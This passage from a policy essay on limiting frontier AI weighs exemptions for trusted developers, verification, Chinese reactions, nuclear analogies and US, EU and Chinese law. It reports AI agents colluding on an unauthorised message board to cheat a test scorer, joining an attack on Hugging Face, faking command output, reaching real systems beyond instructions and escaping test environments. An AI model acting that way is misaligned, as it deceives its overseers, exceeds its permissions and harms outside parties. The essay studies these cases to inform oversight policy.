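Anthropic itself has since argued for limits on trusted developers. In a June passage that Gordon Goldstein quotes, it wrote that a meaningful pause would need leading laboratories in several countries "agreeing to stop under the same conditions", which would leave no exemption for careful companies. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on American companies to slow down. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still rejects a pause and wants to keep the export controls. In Rhodium Group's description of this position, the United States can risk slowing down only if it also slows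 China.

### Five conditions that undermine an exemption

The list below combines arguments that different people make separately, and no single author sets out a test for when an exemption can work. Any one of these conditions could be enough to undermine an exemption.

- **The danger lies in the system, whoever owns it.** The Toda Peace Institute makes this argument against a closed coalition of democracies.
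- **The leader's capabilities spread by theft, publication or distillation.** Dodge and Hochberg argue this, and Anthropic's complaints about distillation support it.
- **Inspectors can't tell exempt work from a violation.** Dodge and Hochberg say this about AI in general, and AI Futures Project says something similar about safety research.
- **The exempt party gains power that nobody can check.** Scher and colleagues worry about a handful of people controlling a superintelligence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that outside evaluators can restrain a company.
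- **Rivals accept only reciprocal limits.** Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an article written with Simon Goldstein, argues that China won't agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place.

### Dangerous systems with careful owners

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them, each supposedly isolated, used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack was not part of their task. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI is one of the first companies that an American exemption would cover.

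Anthropic has had milder incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In a separate British government test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026).

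Anthropic's models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and Amodei says OpenAI's incident did minimal economic damage. A careful developer could learn from such incidents and isolate its models better. So the incidents show only that a developer's good intentions don't guarantee control, not that care makes no difference.

Suppose a careless developer has an 8% chance each year of losing control of a dangerous system, and a careful one has a 2% chance. Over ten years, the careless developer's risk comes to 57% and the careful one's to 18%. Exempting only the careful developer is much better than exempting both, but if the loss of control would be catastrophic, 18% is still far too high. As the Toda Peace Institute points out, such a failure would affect members of a trusted coalition as well as everyone else.

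A government would also need to know that the 2% was right, and the evidence for any such number is poor. In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. In an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made the models safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

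That reassurance will stop holding as models improve. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's could be capable enough to take over the entire internet. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about that report, notes that the company had raised its misalignment rating from "very low" six months earlier. The company had also discovered a gap in a safety filter that had lasted eleven months.

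The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can be the best of the available alternatives and still not be good enough. An exemption based on a ranking of developers could therefore exempt a company that is not good enough.

### What spreads from the leader

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview only to selected partners, because it was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Dodge and Hochberg object that Anthropic had "only delayed" the spread of an offensive capability, not contained it. That seems right, but a delay is valuable if defenders can use it to repair the software that attackers would target, though much less so if the danger can't be fixed.

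Distillation is harder to reconcile with an exemption. If Chinese companies stay only months behind partly because they copy American models, an exempt company that sells access to its models will speed up the developers the limits are meant to slow. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models, and also use those models to speed up their own research. Anthropic wants Congress to clarify that this is illegal and wants American companies to share information about it. These measures should slow the copying. A company could prevent it more reliably by keeping its best models to itself, but the company would lose revenue and the public would lose most of the benefit.

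Governments can impose that secrecy too. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two most recent models, according to Goldstein. But an order like this does nothing to prevent theft, and exempting one developer from the limits would make its weights the most valuable in the world to steal.

### Telling exempt work from cheating

Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could count. Under a ban that covers everyone, inspectors can often ignore this problem, because any sufficiently large training run is a violation whatever its purpose. But if one company is exempt so that it can do large runs for safety research, inspectors have to check that it isn't using those runs to build a better product, or lending its chips to a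 company under the limit.

Investigations in 2026 give some idea of how hard this would be. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the July incident for METR and spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how effective its safeguards were or the full extent of the breach. In more than 7% of the transcripts they examined, agents had deliberately faked the recorded output of a command. Greenblatt says the fakes were tests that anyone could easily notice, but inspectors who rely on logs would have to worry about more convincing ones.

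Even a company investigating itself can miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real systems, and found three. It discovered a fourth, from January, only in August, while preparing transcripts for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million. Foreign inspectors would be unlikely to get that much access.

Foreign inspectors might get even less access than METR did, because evidence that convinces an inspector can also help a competitor. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see extensive private data but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That precaution is sensible, but it means a Chinese official would have to take METR's word for what Anthropic was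 doing. An exemption needs secrecy to keep capabilities from spreading and openness to reassure rivals, and giving a domestic evaluator better access provides only a little of that openness.

### Who can stop the exempt developer

An exempt developer could keep its systems under control and its methods secret and still become too powerful. Dodge and Hochberg argue that Mythos Preview already gave a single private company more offensive cyber capability than states could achieve. A government could threaten to withdraw the exemption, but the threat would weaken as its armed forces and economy came to depend on the developer. If the developer is a state programme, the government that grants the exemption also benefits from it.

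Amodei's solution begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges replies that METR, the group Amodei names, has too few staff and has close social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

The terms have since improved. For the October review of the misalignment section, METR saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't change any conclusions. The same month, Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access as its own risk team and gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). This partly answers the complaint about access but not the one about authority,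 because METR can publish a warning but doesn't have the legal powers of a bank supervisor.

The difference matters when the evaluator and the company disagree. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. If an exemption ended at such a threshold, someone other than the exempt company would have to decide when the company had reached it. Amodei's proposed law would require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, which would help if the law also gave someone the power to order a halt.

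### Why China might refuse second place

Even a perfect domestic check would do little to reassure a rival government. Anthropic's *2028* warns that China's regime could use a newly capable model militarily "in weeks, not years", and a Chinese general could say the same of the United States.

China's public reaction to Amodei's September essay fits Salib's prediction. The essay asked companies to slow down and asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry condemned the essay. Two days later, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quoted Chinese experts who said that Americans for and against a slowdown both wanted to contain China. Chinese officials have reason to exaggerate their anger, since they want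 the chip controls lifted. But they would find it awkward to sign an agreement they had described as containment.

Salib proposes threatening to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual deal. Export controls already give Washington one way to do this. The threat can work only if Washington is also prepared to ease off once China agrees to slow down, because otherwise China gains nothing by agreeing. Amodei, by contrast, would seek China's cooperation while keeping the controls. Rhodium Group's numbers suggest that Salib's deal is better made soon, because the threat would be much weaker if China learned to make enough chips.

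AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests a compromise in which the United States would sell China enough computing power to hold the American lead at a fixed size instead of making it as large as possible. A constant lead may frighten China less than a growing one, but the arrangement would still be designed to keep China in second place.

China might also respond to an exemption with force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that states will sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. They expect this to start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and to escalate to physical attacks on data centres if those fail. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already describes the great powers' position. It needs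 no treaty, unlike Plan A's agreed arrangements for destroying chips.

If they are right, an American exemption would give China a data centre to attack, however responsible the company using it. The threat is far from certain to work, because China would have to notice a decisive project in time, find a way to damage it, and accept the risk of war with a nuclear power. Better export controls would widen the American lead and so give China a stronger reason to take that risk. But the same threat could help a mutual limit last, since neither country could expect a project that broke the limit to be safe from attack.

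### Two classes of state

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows that many states will accept limits that exempt a few others. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China), the only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let international inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament.

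India has always objected to this division and has never joined the treaty, and neither have Pakistan and Israel. All three built nuclear weapons, as did North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. But more than 180 states have accepted the lower status, in most cases for decades, even though the five have kept their weapons.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let both superpowers keep nuclear weapons, so it didn't require the Soviet Union to accept an American monopoly. Many of the states it barred from having them were allies protected by one superpower or the other. An AI regime that exempted only American developers would limit those in China, the main rival of the United States. A closer parallel would exempt both countries and limit everyone else. That might keep dangerous AI from spreading to more countries, but it wouldn't restrict the race between the United States and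 China or remove the danger that one of them loses control of its AI.

Nuclear weapons also suit a two-class system better than AI does. A warhead doesn't pursue goals of its own, so the danger depends largely on who owns it. Neither Japan nor Brazil may have nuclear weapons, so inspectors there don't have to separate legal bombs from illegal ones. An exempt AI company, however, could share a city or even a data centre with companies under the limit. And a government that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 knew roughly what it was giving up, whereas an exempt AI developer would keep improving its systems, so states in the lower class would give up more every year.

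Dodge and Hochberg point out that, even with these advantages, technology and trained staff from Atoms for Peace, an American-led programme of civilian nuclear cooperation that began before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. Some analysts already want to sort countries into classes for access to AI chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended tiers that give better treatment to partners such as India, Israel and Poland. India and Israel are among the states that stayed outside the nuclear treaty. Such tiers can work as export policy because they don't need China's consent, but a mutual limit would need it.

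### One exemption that could last and one that couldn't

A specialised model might predict which mutations would make a virus spread more easily. Vaccine researchers would want it, and terrorists might too. Governments could ban it in general but exempt one laboratory in the United States and one in China. Each laboratory would keep the weights on an isolated cluster and release vaccine designs without giving outsiders access to the model.

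This exemption could be stable. The model can't act by itself, so the danger depends on who uses it. Outsiders can't distil it because they can't query it. Inspectors can check that the cluster runs only the approved model, which is much easier than judging the purpose of open-ended research. The laboratories gain little power over anyone, and both countries have the same rights. The world treats smallpox similarly. Since the disease was eradicated, the World Health Organization has authorised only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, to keep the virus.

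Guarding the weights is the hard part, and it gets harder with each exempted laboratory. If each laboratory has a 1% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak over ten years is 18% with two laboratories and 63% with ten. The exemption would also fail if the laboratories replaced the model with a general-purpose one that could also do biology.

Suppose the United States and China have both capped training, and Washington asks to exempt one American company so that it can build more capable AI researchers to study alignment. Though the purpose is good and the company may be the most careful in the world, its systems could escape its control or help design their successors. A Chinese inspector also couldn't tell whether a more capable model was a tool for safety research or the start of a breakout from the cap.

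Gan's illustrative payoffs show why China would probably refuse to accept the exemption, which would leave it waiting while the other side advanced. Waiting is worth 0.6 to China, and racing is worth 1.0. Washington could offer chips or money worth at least 0.4 to make up the difference, or use Salib's threat to reduce what China could expect from a race.

If throttling cut the value of a race to 0.5, China should in theory accept second place at 0.6. Salib claims it won't, which implies that permanent second place is worth much less than 0.6. If it were worth only 0.2, China would still prefer to race for 0.5, or try to sabotage the company. But throttling would also make a mutual pause, worth 2.5, more attractive, because China's gain from pausing rather than racing would rise from 1.5 to 2.0. The threat of throttling is therefore better suited to winning a reciprocal limit than to winning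 an exemption from one.

China might accept the alignment research if its inspectors could approve each training run and its researchers could do equivalent work under American inspection. MIRI's draft has a similar approval rule for medium-sized runs. The American company could then continue its research, but under the same limits as its Chinese counterparts.

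## Making limits hold at home

Governments would sign an agreement to limit AI, but companies do most of the training. Each government would therefore need the legal power to stop its own developers, and would have to apply the same limits to its armed forces and intelligence agencies. In December 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or China capped training.

### What a government would need to control

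A domestic limit could begin with licences. Before training above the threshold, a developer would have to tell a regulator which data centre it would use and how much compute it needed. Any run above the threshold without a licence would be illegal, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then compare the licence with how the chips were being used. Barnett suggests that some inspectors could work permanently at AI companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors do at American nuclear plants. He would also require companies to report their stocks of chips.

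Inspectors would need access to models that companies haven't released, because a company can use its best model for its own research long before selling it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running on experimental models, so a law that applied only to products would not have covered them.

Penalties would have to match what a company could gain by cheating. Suppose a secret training run would earn it $1 billion and the fine is $1 million. By the deterrence formula used earlier for states, the fine deters the company only if the chance of getting caught is at least 99.9%. A $1 billion fine would deter it if that chance were at least 50%. A regulator could also confiscate chips, and prosecutors could charge executives.

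Whistleblowers would need legal protection too, especially in military projects, where someone who told a foreign inspector about a forbidden training run might go to prison for revealing secrets.

### Laws that mostly require disclosure

Existing laws give governments some of these powers, but mainly over information and products.

| | What developers of advanced models must do | What the authorities can block | What falls largely outside |
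|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | No general duty; security testing is voluntary | Exports of chips and models | Development at home |
| California | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Nothing directly, though a court can order changes | Smaller developers and federal projects |
| European Union | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents | Sale of a model in the EU | Military projects, and research before release |
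| China | Pass a security assessment and register certain public services | Launch of a public service | Systems that the public can't use |

Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that a federal executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for security assessments and ruled out compulsory licensing before release. The same month, the Commerce Department required export licences for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which Mills describes as the first US export controls applied directly to model weights. The government can evidently act quickly under existing laws, but export law only governs who receives a model, so it cannot stop a company from training one.

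*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all centre on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. It calls this the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable defence of a safety law, but a company's published safety plan wouldn't prove to China that the company had no forbidden training run under way. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

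The EU's AI Act has stronger penalties. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". That threshold is ten times the training compute that MIRI's treaty would allow, and exceeding it only brings extra duties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to such a model, fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and order it to withdraw the model from the EU market. The developer could still train the model and use it elsewhere.

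China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023 and deal largely with what services may tell the public. They don't cover a company or institute that develops a model without offering it to people in mainland China. In November 2026 the country's planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of a system, according to ifeng's "China fits AI with a 'safety valve'". The government can also give companies orders that aren't in any published law, so it may be able to enforce more than its statutes show, though a rival would have trouble checking orders it couldn't read.

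### The fight over state laws

The White House and some members of Congress want to replace state AI laws with one national standard, a step called federal pre-emption. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the campaign group EPIC has contested every federal move since then and argues that only Congress could override the states.

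Congress has tried to set national rules for AI developers. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and have the leading laboratories audited twice a year (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes as a national system of audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with heavier duties for bigger developers.

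Neither had become law by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections, though a federal standard could follow.

An international limit would need federal law, because states can't make treaties with other countries. But a federal law that suspended the states' powers and required only audits in return could leave nobody in the country able to restrict development. Even at the threefold yearly rate, the compute needed for a dangerous system would fall 27-fold during the three-year suspension.

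### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The suit relies on the state's general ban on unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, so it tests how much a government can do without a law that limits development.

The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during testing and, weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company admitted to Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly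 disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

These are allegations, and the undisclosed incidents may have been minor. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But if the figures are right, the public heard about only a third of the cases. California's frontier AI law might not have required OpenAI to disclose more. As passed in 2025, it makes a company report a loss of control if someone dies or is injured, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. An inspector looking for early signs of danger would want to know about the undisclosed incidents too.

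The fines are small. Eighty violations would cost about $400,000, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities, although a court might count many more violations if it treated each misleading statement separately. A court order would matter more. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, and such an order could restrict how the company tests models. But it would bind only OpenAI and would come after the harm had occurred.

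### Limits on the government itself

A government willing to restrain AI companies may still refuse limits on its own use of AI. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Next Web describes the dispute in "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case" (October 2026).

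Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026). That ruling still stood in mid-November.

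The dispute was over a contractor's restrictions on how the government uses AI, not over limits on how capable AI may become. A president could find such restrictions intolerable and still accept a limit on capability that also bound China. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But a Pentagon that worries about an American supplier's influence will worry much more about Chinese inspectors who can see what its chips are doing.

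Negotiators could reduce the problem by having armed forces train their models at inspected civilian sites and use secret sites only to run them. Inspectors would need to confirm that each secret site was too small for a forbidden training run, perhaps by checking its power supply. How well this works depends on the limit. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a secret site could hold nearly 80,000 H100s, but under MIRI's limit it could hold fewer than 80, which is probably too few for a modern army. Under either limit, running models in secret would be unsafe once the models could do AI research.

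### Whether the politics would hold

A ten-year agreement signed in 2027 would have to survive three American presidential elections. If each had a 20% chance of producing a president who abandoned it, the agreement would have about an even chance of lasting. An executive order is the easiest limit to issue and to revoke. A statute is harder to undo. A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, so one that was ratified would start with support from both parties.

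Markets would add to the pressure. According to Smith, technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, which gave Democrats both chambers of Congress from January. Share prices fall for many reasons, but if the prospect of tougher oversight contributed much to that loss, a real cap would frighten many people with pensions. The Next Web reported in "Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out" (October 2026) that five large American companies have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, some of it on leases of up to 30 years. Much of this spending makes sense only if AI keeps improving or many more people pay to use it.

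The design of a limit affects who would oppose it. Under MIRI's agreement, data centres could still earn money, but a company whose value depends on its next model would be badly hurt. Plan A would hurt both less. Barnett favours allowing continued use of existing models partly because it makes limits politically easier. This concession weakens as people come to expect better models, for instance because a new model has helped to find a medical treatment.

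Barnett also expects companies to lobby hard. Their leaders reached their positions partly because they believe in advanced AI, and they stand to gain enormously from it. The companies might use their own models to persuade voters, and he cites one case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. But in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

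Public opinion might help, though more with some limits than others. In November, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's "Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure". Opponents complained mainly about electricity bills, water and pollution. People with those worries might support a cap on new data centres, which Davidson leans towards for other reasons. They would have less reason to support Plan A, which needs huge numbers of new data centres, or a ban on AI research, which would not lower their bills.

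### Should one country slow down alone?

On 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair-competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and later incidents. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development. If the groups won, the court would stop only these five American companies, and Chinese developers could continue.

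Gan models what happens when a leading country restrains its developers while a follower, six months behind, keeps racing. Two of the modeled restraints make matters worse. One is a risk ceiling, which slows development just enough to keep each month's danger below a set level. The other is a lag, which makes companies do their research with AI models that are some months old.

Without a foreign rival, the ceiling lowers the leader's risk of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the lag lowers it to 68%. With a rival racing, both measures raise the global risk, from 80% if the leader does nothing to 97% with the ceiling and 87% with the lag.

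This happens because both measures slow the leader near the end, when its AI systems are most dangerous. At full speed, the leader covers the second half of the model's capability scale in about 3 of the 18 months, but three-quarters of the danger falls there. If the leader slows down there, the follower keeps learning from it and almost catches up. Two highly dangerous projects then run at the same time for longer, and the follower obeys no ceiling and learns about safety only half as fast. The chance that the follower causes the catastrophe rises from 13% to 47% under the ceiling and to 36% under the lag.

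Other measures do better, as the middle column of the table shows.

| What the leader does | Global risk if the danger ends when one country finishes | Global risk if it lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Applies a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Makes research use older models | 87% | 97% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
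| Spends 25% of compute on safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of compute and spends 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 94% |

The 5% limit works better than the ceiling because it spreads the delay over the whole period, including the early months when models are less dangerous. The pause with safety research comes before the most dangerous stage, and the research builds knowledge that makes later models safer. But by the end of the pause the follower has just caught up, so a government that restarted a month late would lose its lead.

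If both countries pause for 12 months, the risk is 27%, hardly lower than the 29% if the leader pauses alone. An agreement helps because it allows a longer pause. If both pause for 24 months, the risk is 7%, whereas a leader that paused alone for that long would fall behind.

The leader can pause for longer by making itself harder to copy. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader would allow a pause of about 15 months and cut the risk to 18%. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, would allow a pause of about 13 months, with a risk of 24%.

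These numbers are illustrative, and the ranking depends on one large assumption. In the middle column, the danger ends everywhere as soon as either country has AI that surpasses the best human experts, perhaps because the winner uses it to prevent disasters elsewhere. In the last column, the follower's project stays dangerous until it reaches that level too. There, the ceiling and lag no longer raise the global risk, but only because a race is already almost certain to end in catastrophe. The 12-month pause with safety research barely helps.

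Under that harsher assumption, the follower's own safety matters most. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader normally does, the risk after the leader's longest pause would be 62% instead of 94%. If it kept its slower programme but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47%. A country that slows down alone therefore has good reason to share its safety research, as long as it can do so without sharing ways to make AI more capable.

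Gan's result is a reason to be careful with Amodei's proposed speed limits. If the limits began to constrain companies only when AI had nearly taken over its own improvement, they would delay American companies at about the same stage as the risk ceiling does. Export controls might offset some of the harm, but only if they slowed China enough.

### Preparing before anyone agrees

A government can build the means to enforce a limit before it decides to impose one. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington proposed 23 measures in response to the employees' letter, chosen to cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research turns out to be harmless. It wants Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of such research and to protect whistleblowers. It also proposes giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing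 body, at least $84 million a year, enough to buy about 2,700 H100s at the price in MIRI's draft.

Several of the measures would make inspections easier to accept. Government and industry would build test hardware, offer prizes for ways to verify what chips are doing, and construct a complete data centre that outsiders could check. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other side's help. IFP also suggests using the existing dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. This work would help even a government that hadn't chosen between MIRI's design and Plan A, because both depend on inspecting data centres.

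IFP also proposes writing a rule now that would give companies incentives to move compute and staff away from automated research if it crossed a danger threshold. Companies could shift those resources to spreading the use of existing AI or to making further automation safer. Such a rule would be easier to pass than a ban because companies could keep earning money. But the two uses may carry very different risks when a rival is racing. In Gan's figures, a year's pause leaves a 71% risk if all the compute serves customers and a 29% risk if the research compute moves to safety.

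## Writing rules for AI systems that keep changing

A licence covers the training run a developer has described, but the developer can keep changing the model for months after the run ends. Better methods also change what a given number of FLOP can produce. A law that depends on one inspection, or on a threshold chosen in a particular year, can therefore go out of date even if every company obeys it.

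### Why one approval isn't enough

Suppose a regulator tests a model in March, finds it safe and lets the developer sell it. By September the developer may have trained it further, connected it to new tools, let it work for days instead of minutes, and set hundreds of copies to work together. The model still has the same name, but the March tests did not cover any of these changes.

Further training changes a model's weights, so a regulator has to decide how much change makes a new model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, as a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. This threshold is easy to apply, but removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that much compute.

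New tools can give a model new abilities without changing its weights. Developers surround a model with software, called scaffolding, that lets it search the web, run code and keep track of long tasks. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that scaffolding remains a key factor in progress, and that agents with search or code execution are increasingly useful for designing biological materials. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build with them, so neither set may cover a danger that appears only when someone adds tools to an approved model. Letting an unchanged model compute for longer before it answers can also make it more capable.

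Cooperation between agents is the hardest change to test for. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face shared what they learned on a message board. If each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out of its test environment, a regulator who runs one agent a hundred times has about a 10% chance of seeing an escape. But if 1,200 agents work at once and any that finds a way out can tell the rest, there is a 70% chance that they all learn one.

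A regulator could instead approve a whole configuration, including the weights, the tools, the longest running time and the number of copies. The developer would have to return to the regulator before going beyond that configuration. Companies change their products too often for a full review each time, so small changes would probably need only a notice. This approach would still not cover the period before approval. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself.

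### Four possible triggers

Regulators also need a trigger, meaning some fact about a model or its developer that brings the rules into force. The table compares four.

| Trigger | What someone measures | When regulators can know it | How it goes out of date | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in training | Before the run, from the developer's plan | Smaller runs become dangerous, while ordinary runs outgrow the threshold | Stop just below it, distil a larger model or under-report |
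| Measured capability | Results on tests of dangerous abilities | During or after training | Models master the tests, and new dangers have no test yet | Train the model to fail, or test it without its best tools |
| Company size or spending | Revenue, or the cost of the computing | Cost roughly in advance, revenue after the year ends | Computing gets cheaper, and new companies grow quickly | Move the work to a separate firm, or shift costs |
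| Argued safety case | Whether reviewers accept the developer's evidence | After the developer has written it and reviewers have judged it | A change in the model or its use undermines an assumption | Leave out unfavourable evidence |

*LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) advised California on its AI law. It compares triggers for regulation by how closely they track risk, how hard they are to evade, how clear they are to companies and how well they adapt. It recommends compute as a first filter, because compute is clear and fairly hard to evade, followed by capability tests, because they track risk more closely.

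Compute is a less clear measure if nobody checks the figures. Ansari found that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain rely on what developers report about their own training and have no independent technical way to verify it. A single compute threshold also doesn't account for what a model is trained on. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn write in *Beyond FLOPs* that the US Treasury bans some investments in Chinese AI if the model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or more than 10^24 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. The two lawyers also worry that developers will stop training just below a threshold and release models that make more mistakes as a result.

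New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, covers models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million of computing to train. It also tries to close a loophole by covering models distilled from them, which California's law doesn't mention. But as computing gets cheaper, larger training runs will fall below New York's cost threshold. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its theoretical speed. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million, so the law covers it. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, the same run will cost less than $100 million after about 15 months, and the law will no longer cover it.

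Revenue mostly shows which companies can afford the paperwork. A laboratory with billions from investors may earn almost nothing until it sells a product, so it could train a very dangerous model before passing California's $500 million revenue threshold.

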